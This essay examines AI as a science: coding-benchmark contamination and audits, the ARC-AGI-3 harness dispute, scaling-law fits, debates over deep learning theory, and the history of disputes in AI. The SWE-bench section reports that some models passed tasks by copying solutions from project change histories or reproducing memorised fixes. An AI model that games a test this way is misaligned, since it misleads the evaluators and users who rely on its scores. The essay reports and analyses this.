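Contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material in training, has already damaged an important coding benchmark. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 problems and kept 500. Each problem describes a fault in a real open-source project, and the model passes if its changes to the code pass a set of tests it has not seen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and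 they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often the tests rejected correct answers, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned.

The auditors picked these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room to improve without passing flawed problems.

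A model that remembered the answers could score higher. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the record score. The scores alone cannot rule out that the gain came from memory, though this evidence does not prove that it did.

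OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

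If so many tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% is suspicious. A model with that score fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents counted as broken, or 105 of the 249 the engineers counted. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete answer can pass, but OpenAI's figures include only about 30 of these in the agents' count and 69 in the engineers'. That leaves at least 26 or 36 tasks that the model passed despite faulty instructions or overly strict tests. It may have passed some by guessing well what a project's maintainers wanted, and others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

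OpenAI sells models that compete on these tests, so it has an interest in how people measure coding ability. But it had created one benchmark and endorsed the other, so it probably had little reason to exaggerate their flaws. The audits also show that the field can repair its standards. Engineers could read a task and mostly agree that it was broken, because they share a good understanding of correct code.

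### One model, two scores

Researchers have no such shared understanding of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compresses long conversations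 so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000 and the other cost $26,000, presumably because the model had less to work out again in the higher-scoring run.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the company preserved the model's reasoning and compressed the conversation. The complaint has some merit, because people remember their recent thoughts when they play a new game, and developers who use these models can switch on the same features.

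ARC Prize had good reason to be strict, however. According to The Decoder, it kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard to measure the model's intelligence, not that of engineers who build aids for particular games. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is weak evidence against Astra's higher score, since ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter harness as managing memory in general, not for any one game.

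The two scores caused more confusion when people compared models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Of that 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

Both of Astra's scores are accurate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter harness is better for measuring what Astra can do with its developer's tools. OpenAI's launch page says the 99.9% score reaches the benchmark's ceiling. More tests will not settle the dispute, which is about how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the model.

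### The case against chasing scores

Critics of benchmarks mainly complain that researchers explore too little and draw conclusions too readily. Lotfi and colleagues make the first complaint, arguing that a new approach must compete immediately with systems that others have spent years tuning, so ideas whose value will only appear later get little support. They point out that researchers had built neural translation systems by 1997, but statistical ones dominated until data and computers improved. A scientist at Apple explained the incentive to Koch and Peterson, saying that adding data and computation is guaranteed to bring some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

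These examples show delay, which may have done little harm. Neural translation did eventually win on benchmarks, and it may have lost earlier because the computers of the 1990s were too slow. Ideas that disappeared for good would be better evidence, but it is hard to tell which of them would have worked, so the size of the harm is unknown.

The complaint about weak conclusions comes from *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Most comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and the researchers introducing it often choose favourable datasets and know their own method best. One neutral study compared methods for predicting survival times, such as how long patients live. Almost any method could take almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the metric and how the results were combined.

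This seems to contradict Hardt's finding that rankings are stable. Those rankings probably held up because everyone competed on the same large dataset, whereas rankings are fragile when each team selects a few datasets for itself. If so, the remedy is stricter common benchmarks. But Herrmann and colleagues also object that researchers treat experiments as contests to win instead of finding out why a method works, and even a perfectly reliable ranking would not address that objection.

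Defenders of benchmarks can point to the results. Even Koch and Peterson, who dislike much about the monoculture, conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outsiders set their agenda. The progress did follow that change, but its cause is less certain because computers also became enormously faster over the same period.

A contest can quickly identify a better method and draw attention to it, but it cannot make up for missing data or weak methods. Two examples from other sciences illustrate this. Structural biologists had long held a contest every other year to predict the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the task the second time the company entered. Sociologists held a similar contest in 2017, the Fragile Families challenge, but their data were too sparse for the machine learning of the time. In AI, benchmarks were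 probably essential to how fast researchers recognised deep learning, but less important to whether it worked.

### A mature standard without a theory

A field with good benchmarks is fairly mature by the test Kuhn proposed in 1970. The benchmark is the puzzle, the leading system provides clues if its developers share their methods, and a top score that keeps rising is a reason to expect success. Koch and Peterson compare small gains on a benchmark to normal science.

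AI research has matured in its standards of evaluation and, since deep learning took over, in its methods, but not in its principles. Chollet told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering". The field also resembles what Collins called rapid discovery, because researchers earn more credit for setting a new benchmark record than for reopening an old argument.

Agreement on a benchmark tends not to last as long as agreement on principles. ImageNet guided research for nearly a decade, but OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and on its replacement within eight months. When two thermometers give different readings, a physicist can use the theory of heat to work out which is wrong. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how far a coding score should fall on unfamiliar code, or of what success at unfamiliar games implies about other work. Each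 new benchmark therefore needs its own evidence that it measures what people care about.

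## Laws that predict and theories that explain

AI researchers have formulas that predict how a language model's errors shrink as the model grows, but they have no equivalent of the theory of heat. A formula can predict well without explaining anything. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule for the planets: the square of the time a planet takes to circle the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance. The rule gives the length of Jupiter's year but doesn't explain why distant planets move slowly. Almost seventy years later Newton derived it from his law of gravitation, which explained why the rule holds and showed where it fails. The rule is slightly off for Jupiter because a planet's own mass also matters, and the planets disturb one another's orbits.

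### A formula for a model's error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computation. The best-known one for language models is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the error that training reduces. It is the average, over a text, of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.
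- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word.
- A and B determine how much loss comes from having a finite model and finite text, and the exponents α and β determine how fast those two parts shrink.

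Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes and finding the values that best fit the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Its size term is 482.01 ÷ (70 billion)^0.3478, or 0.0815, and its data term is 2085.43 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or 0.0752. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.974, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

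Doubling both the parameters and the text takes roughly four times the computation and lowers the predicted loss only to 1.940. According to this fit, 92% of Chinchilla's loss would remain even with unlimited parameters and text.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used laws for language models in 2020. Within one family of architectures, loss followed simple curves in computation, data and model size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that one might expect the loss of such a complicated system to depend on its settings in a tangled way.

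Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional computation on a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers should double the training text whenever they double the model's size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists the causes that later researchers found for the disagreement, including whether to count the computation in a network's last layer, how long to run the warmup period at the start of training, and whether to include some parameters in the total. Nobody had a theory that could show which law was right, so researchers needed more experiments to settle the matter.

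The 2022 paper also contained errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of model size and training text in three ways, and the one that used the formula above disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. This lowered the implied ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the other two methods and with how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla.

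A program fits the constants by starting from many initial guesses and improving each until the errors stop shrinking. The usual grid has 4,500 starting points, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls its boundaries and spacing "entirely heuristic". DeepMind's program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The same mistake made the margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. DeepMind's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a text of 100 billion tokens.

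The table shows the losses that the two sets of constants predict, using the unrounded 2022 values and 20 tokens per parameter throughout.

| Model | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion parameters | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The two fits predict almost the same loss for a model in the middle of the experimental range, but their predictions diverge as models grow. For the largest model, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.806, which is below 1.817, the "irreducible" loss that no model could reach under the 2024 constants. The irreducible loss is therefore an estimate that depends on the fit, rather than an established fact about language.

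The errors probably did little practical harm, because the other two methods had already produced sound recommendations, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms. They may have misled theorists more. Besiroglu and colleagues note that some had used the published constants when trying to explain scaling laws.

### From loss to performance on tasks

A model with a lower loss is not always better at a given task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped after a long flat stretch, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to forecast.

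The forecast can also depend on which text the analyst uses to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4's web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

The 39% comes from existing experiments, many of them with small models, so it is not a failure rate for 2026 systems. Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may fix the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even when the architecture changes. A company that enlarges its own model on its own data can therefore probably forecast better than an outsider who compares models from different companies.

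Scoring rules cause some of the irregularity by making gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model earns credit for a ten-step problem only if it gets every step right. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score goes from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Awarding credit for each step would make scores rise more smoothly, but *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work in which performance on some tasks stayed irregular even with carefully chosen scoring rules.

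One way to get better forecasts is to replace the formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that learns to predict how models will do on tasks as they scale. On average, it outperformed a standard S-shaped scaling law by 44% across 66 tasks. But the network is as hard to understand as the models whose scores it predicts, so it improves prediction without adding any explanation.

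### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

In reinforcement learning, the quantity of interest is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is the computation spent, R₀ is the initial pass rate and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and R_max, and s determines how steep the curve is.

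*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of percentage points. Both account on average for more than 99% of the variation, but only the S-curve has a ceiling, so their forecasts can differ widely at larger amounts of computation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pass rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with a steepness of 1 and a halfway point of 10,000 hours of chip time. The S-curve then gives 40% at 10,000 hours and 46.7% at 20,000. The simpler law, drawn through the same two points, adds 6.7 points per doubling. At a million hours, the S-curve gives 59.6% and the simpler law gives 84%.

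Researchers therefore cannot use a good fit to determine where improvement stops. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Forecasts in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the computation, but those in coding and planning were more variable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* measures pass rates on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so its law does not answer Sutskever's question of how well models cope with unfamiliar ones.

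Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, for example by letting it try several times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. Because the formula follows from probability theory, its limits are clear. It fails if the model repeats the same mistake, and it is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer. Letting a model reason for longer is harder to analyse, since each step depends on the ones before, and any law for it has to come from measurements.

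### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. In his speech he complained that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his complaint as being about a growing collection of tricks that work well in practice but are very poorly understood. Rahimi and Recht's follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), explains that they meant "alchemy" as a name for a methodology that produces practical results, not as an insult.

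In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He also thought the charge dangerous. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge on a good solution, although it did in practice.

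Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was pedagogy. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that researchers could pass on their insights and newcomers would not mistake the work for magic.

LeCun's point about neural networks is strong because it identifies a real harm of insisting on theory too early. His list of inventions is weaker evidence because it contains only technologies that eventually got a theory, so it cannot show how often this happens or how long it takes. Alchemists also made useful discoveries, but their theory of matter was a dead end. Still, LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their quarrel suggests, since Rahimi never asked anyone to give up methods that work.

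### What theory can and cannot derive

Rahimi spoke a year after an experiment upset the main theoretical approach to deep learning. The essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how theorists had been looking for guarantees that, roughly, a network's error on new data is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the range of patterns the network can fit and shrinks with more data.

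In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, with random ones. Ordinary networks learned the random labels perfectly. A network cannot learn anything general from random labels, so on new images from ten classes it will be wrong about 90% of the time. The theory bounds this error by adding a penalty to the training error. Since the training error is zero, the penalty has to be at least 90 percentage points. If the penalty depends only on the kind of network and the training method, it is just as large when the labels are correct. The theory then guarantees only that the network does no worse than guessing, although it does far better. An explanation of why networks generalise therefore has to take account of the data.

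Classical theory also implied that a model with too many parameters would fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes "double descent", which contradicts this. As a network grows, its error on new data first rises, as the theory predicts, but falls again once the network is large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

Theorists have since had more success with narrower questions. One concerns the learning rate, or step size, used in training. If the loss is pictured as a valley with curvature *h* and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so the network lands on the other side of the valley but closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and every step takes it further away. The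 boundary is at a curvature of 2/η, here 20. Experimenters found that when they compute each step from the full training set, the curvature climbs to about this value and stays there. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now explain in some detail why it stays. Theorists cannot yet explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

Theory has also saved developers money. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, so a developer would have to search again on an expensive model. Theorists studied networks of infinite width and worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays almost the same as width changes. Developers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully account for how well this works, since real networks are far from infinitely wide.

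The exponents in scaling laws have been much harder to derive. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first theory that predicts one for modern language models when only the amount of text limits performance. The theory uses two properties of the text. The strength of the relation between words *n* tokens apart falls as n^−c, and the avoidable uncertainty about the next token that remains after *n* tokens of context falls as n^−g.

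In a text of D tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance at which n^(−c) equals D^(−1/2), which is n = D^(1/(2c)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty shows that the avoidable loss falls as D^(−g/(2c)). If c were 1, a value chosen for simplicity, a hundred times more text would let the model use ten times as much context. Cagnetta and colleagues measured g as 0.325 for a collection of short children's-style stories, so the avoidable loss would fall to 10^(−0.325), or 47%, of its previous value.

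They report a very good match with experiments on two collections of text and two types of transformer. The match is more impressive than a good fit would be, because the theory has no constants to adjust. But counting every long passage directly is infeasible, so they estimated g from trained models, and the prediction does not come from the text alone. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach, which they expect to fail for shallow networks. Both collections are small by commercial standards, and the result does not cover models limited by size or computation.

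### Is a general theory emerging?

Simon and colleagues expect a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that treats training much as physics treats moving objects and predicts averages over the whole network without following each weight. They concede that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can measure everything inside them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop too.

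The online essay *quick paper review* objects that theorists have mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found, and that the main practical success, the rescaling of settings, could have come from experiments or much simpler models. It also argues that learning mechanics would not reveal what any particular network has learned, and so would fall short of the paper's title even if it succeeded. The first objection resembles Lakatos's test of novel prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues' result partly answers it, because the power law was already known but nobody had been able to derive its exponent.

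The dispute is partly about how much a theory must cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the theoretical approaches, finds that each approach leaves something out and that scaling relations "do not replace mechanistic understanding". Lotfi and colleagues point out that theories in other sciences are also usually partial and hold only under certain conditions. By that standard, a few sound theories of particular phenomena would be a respectable start, but they are not yet foundational principles.

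Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead examine a trained network and try to identify the features it represents and the steps by which it computes an answer. For example, they have studied small networks trained to add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Some of these networks represent numbers as waves, which amounts to placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles. This method explains why such a network can add pairs it never saw in training, which no scaling law explains.

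Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own work to physics. They call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that depends on human judgement, and note that its practitioners have no shared formal definition of a mechanism. Its findings usually concern one model, so they are little help in predicting what a model ten times larger will do. Interpretability nevertheless has practical uses. In the discussion under *quick paper review*, one participant writes that at least one leading company uses in production a tool derived from simplified models of how networks store features.

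### Steam engines and a graded test

LeCun wrote that blaming researchers for the lack of theory was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. In the years between, engineers built far better engines without knowing how efficient an engine could be. In modern terms, Carnot's result is that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C (423 kelvins) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvins), the limit is 28%. The limit applies to every design, including ones that nobody has built, and engineers can see from the formula that hotter steam would raise it.

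The comparison with steam engines supports LeCun's claim that a technology can improve for decades without a theory, but it doesn't show that lacking one is harmless. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the same history to argue that people needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters, and that AI is in a similar position. Carnot also had an easier target, because everyone agreed that an engine's purpose was to get work out of heat. AI researchers haven't agreed on a single quantity that a theory of intelligence should set limits on.

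The steam engine suggests a way to grade theoretical maturity by what researchers can do with their laws and theories.

| Grade | Does AI meet it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fits past data | Yes | Formulas for loss and pass rates fit closely, after corrections |
| Predicts larger models | Yes for loss, partly for tasks | Loss follows the same curves within a family; 18 of 46 tasks improve predictably |
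| Predicts new designs | Rarely | Developers usually have to test a new design and fit its law again |
| Derives limits | Only for narrow questions | The curvature limit of 2/η; no general limit on capability |

These grades apply to particular quantities, so a field can have a high grade for one and a low grade for another. For instance, theorists can derive the curvature at which training becomes unstable, but nobody can reliably forecast scores on many ordinary tests.

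The grade for new designs is the most open to dispute. Simon and colleagues cite training procedures that researchers developed partly from theory, but also call it "fundamentally unclear" why some procedures work better than others. After much debate, researchers tried two very different kinds of image network and found that both performed about equally well with the same data, computation and training methods. Cagnetta and colleagues did predict a single exponent for two designs, though both were transformers.

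AI has no formula for limits like Carnot's, which an engineer in 1830 could have used to calculate how much an engine could still be improved. Researchers can only estimate the apparent limits in AI, such as the floor E in the loss formula and the ceiling R_max in reinforcement learning, by extending a curve beyond the data. Two fits to the same DeepMind experiments gave different values for E.

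## Rival schools of AI from 1956 to 1990

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For most of the next 35 years the field had nothing like a scaling law, and common benchmarks arrived only in the late 1980s, so the best evidence of how far researchers agreed is what they argued about and how they worked. Vayre (2022) places AI's first waves of success and failure in these decades, so it is also possible to compare agreement among researchers with the field's successes and failures.

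### Thirty disputes in twenty-five years

Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, described the field's history as a list of disputes. He had helped write the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic, and he warned readers that he was a partisan in some of the disputes. Each entry pairs two opposed positions and gives rough dates for when the argument began and ended. He counted about thirty disputes in AI's first quarter-century, with an average of fifteen active at any one time. The table lists six of them.

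| Dispute | When it was live | Result, according to Newell |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols or continuous quantities | From 1955 | AI separated from cybernetics |
| Rules of thumb or guaranteed methods | 1955–65 | AI became isolated within computer science |
| Imitating people or engineering a solution | From 1955 | AI divided internally |
| Search or knowledge | 1965–80 | The field broadened |
| Knowledge as statements or as procedures | 1970–80, again from 1980 | Theorem proving lost its central place |
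| Step-by-step or parallel computation | 1955–65, again from 1975 and 1980 | Work began on distributed systems, then on new neural ones |

By his dates, 11 disputes were active in 1957, 15 in 1967, 18 in 1972 and 17 in 1982. If AI had been acquiring its first paradigm in Kuhn's sense, the number should have fallen. But the dates are his recollections, mostly rounded to five years, and he suspected that the number of disputes grows with the number of scientists. He also knew of no similar list for another science, so there is no basis for judging whether these counts are high.

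The closest thing to a comparison is his recollection that game theory, information theory and linear programming, neighbouring fields that began at about the same time, had fewer disputes than AI. Each grew up around one striking theorem, so his recollection fits Kuhn's view that a single impressive achievement can end a contest between schools. AI had many working programs but no result that everyone had to build on.

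### Disputes that ended without an answer

The dispute that did most to define AI was about what kind of system could be intelligent. Researchers in pattern recognition and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, described intelligence with continuous quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a network. Their opponents described it with symbols and programs. Newell thought theories expressed in such different terms were almost impossible to compare.

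Other disputes divided researchers along the same lines. Those who preferred continuous systems tended to study recognition and learning and took their ideas from the biology of the brain, while the symbolic researchers studied problem-solving and drew on psychology. By 1965 the two groups had largely separated, the first into electrical engineering departments and the second into computer science. In 1971 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

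AI therefore became more united partly because the people who disagreed had left. An analyst who measured agreement in AI conference papers would have found more of it after 1971 than before, although nobody had settled whether intelligence needs symbols or networks. Kuhn advised identifying a community before asking what its members share, but this would not be enough to keep the analyst from mistaking the agreement for a resolution of the dispute. Because the community had drawn its own boundary, the analyst would also have to ask who used to belong.

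The dispute over whether to write knowledge as statements or as procedures also faded before either side had won. In the late 1960s it seemed possible that one theorem-proving program would do the reasoning in any intelligent system. Programmers would give it a list of true statements, and it would combine them to derive new ones. But it treated every statement alike, with no guidance about which to combine. A list of 100 statements has 4,950 pairs to try, and each new conclusion makes the list longer. Critics wanted programmers to write knowledge as procedures, which would include instructions for when to use it.

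Newell judged that any computation needs both statements and procedures, and that the arguments were largely inconclusive. Research on theorem proving nevertheless nearly stopped. Around 1980, researchers in Europe revived it with Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer proves what follows from them. One would expect this if people stop arguing out of impatience rather than because they have changed their minds.

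Several disputes came back more than once. For example, researchers compared step-by-step and parallel computation in the 1950s, when the parallel systems were mostly simple networks, some of them modelled on nerve cells. They compared them again in the mid-1970s, when a speech-recognition program called Hearsay-II used a few dozen specialised processes that shared their results. By 1980 some were proposing networks with millions of simple elements. Newell considered whether each return refined the question, as in the spiral that Shwed and Bearman later found in climate research, but decided that it looked more like wandering.

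He still thought the field had progressed, because a science progresses by accumulating theories, data and techniques, and its disputes are a poor record of that. He described the first 25 years of AI as a period of accumulation in which few scientific questions were settled for good. If he was right, we can learn little about how fast a field is moving by counting its open disputes, and the link Kuhn drew between agreement and speed of progress is weaker than it looks.

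### One paradigm or two

Newell also thought Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's research programmes were too large as units to be of much use for AI. He believed the field had had one paradigm, or at most two, and a handful of research programmes.

Heuristic search was the best candidate for the single paradigm. A program starts with a goal, a list of permitted steps, and a description of the problem, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. It tries sequences of steps, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to pick out promising positions and abandon the rest. By 1965 it was clear that the main AI programs all worked this way, although their authors had written them for different tasks.

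The possible second paradigm was the use of knowledge. In 1977 Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert declared that the field had already moved from programs that searched with little knowledge of their subject to programs that relied on a great deal of it. Newell doubted that this was a paradigm shift, because knowledge-based programs still searched unless their problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge they had been given. He thought the field had become broader, since an intelligent system has to search for solutions and also search its memory for knowledge that might guide it to them.

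His objection is convincing up to a point, because a paradigm that has replaced another should not still need the old one. But he had helped to invent heuristic search, so he had a reason to see continuity. Goldstein and Papert had the opposite incentive, because they were taking part in the revolution they announced. The episode shows how hard it is to apply Kuhn's terms to a field while it is still changing.

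### Shared tools and no agreed goal

Researchers agreed more about tools. By 1982 almost everyone in AI wrote programs in LISP, a language designed to handle lists of symbols. They also agreed on the unusual idea that a program could serve as an experiment, in which a researcher tested a theory of reasoning by writing it as code and running it.

Fleck (1982) reached a similar conclusion in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how the scientific establishment influenced AI. He described the field's tools, techniques, models and theories, and its standards for choosing among them, as a paradigmatic structure. He traced the field's conflicts to its goal, because intelligence was not well defined and each group of researchers tended to have its own unstated definition. The two findings are compatible. A few well-funded laboratories, such as those DARPA supported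 at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, can spread a programming language through their software and graduates, but people can use the language without agreeing on what they are trying to build.

Research on learning is a small example of how a shared tool could make a field more coherent. Before the late 1970s, anyone who built a learning program had to define the range of programs it could turn itself into and invent a way for it to find better ones. Each researcher chose differently, and Newell recalled that the results did not add up to a coherent effort. Then researchers adopted production systems, which are programs made entirely of if-then rules. A production system can learn by adding a rule or adding a condition to an existing one. Researchers no longer had to define the range of possible programs themselves, so they could concentrate on how a system finds better ones, and their programs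 had much in common.

This looks like normal science on a small scale. He warned at the time that if production systems were the wrong kind of program to explore, everyone would be going down an unproductive path together. Agreeing on a method can make work cumulative whether or not the method is good.

In 1973 James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside AI, argued that the field had no core. His report, published by Britain's Science Research Council, sorted AI research into three activities: automating practical tasks, using computers to study the brain, and building robots. He thought that automation and brain research were both worthwhile but had little to do with each other. The claim that AI was one field therefore depended on robot research to connect them, and he found that research disappointing.

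John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, replied that Lighthill had left out AI's real subject, which was the study of problem-solving itself, whether by people or machines and for whatever purpose.

Newell's history gives some support to both McCarthy and Lighthill. Heuristic search was a general problem-solving technique that had appeared in programs for chess, logic and assigning work on assembly lines, as McCarthy's answer would suggest. But the split between people who wanted to imitate human thought and people who wanted to engineer good solutions existed from the start and showed little sign of ending. Researchers picked a side early, stayed on it, and understood the other side only superficially. Lighthill was right that the two groups had different purposes, but probably wrong that they had nothing in common.

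In 1985 Rogers Hall and Dennis Kibler proposed that much of the apparent confusion in AI arose because researchers held several distinct views of what their work was for and how to do it, and seldom stated them. Without recommending any one view, they asked researchers to say which they held, so that readers could judge each paper by the right standard.

### Counting methods at the 1990 conference

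*A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) used counts rather than impressions to describe the papers from AAAI-90, a leading American conference. One person read 150 of the 160 papers and recorded each one's purpose and the methods used to convince readers. He left out ten papers that he did not understand or that did not fit the coding scheme.

The survey sorted the papers by purpose. Some defined a model (an abstract, usually formal description of behaviour or of a task) or proved theorems about one. Some presented or analysed an algorithm. Others presented a system, meaning several components working together on a task too large for one algorithm. Cohen called the 104 papers that dealt only with models or algorithms "model-centered" and the 37 that dealt only with systems "system-centered". Eight papers were hybrids of the two, and one fitted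 none of these groups.

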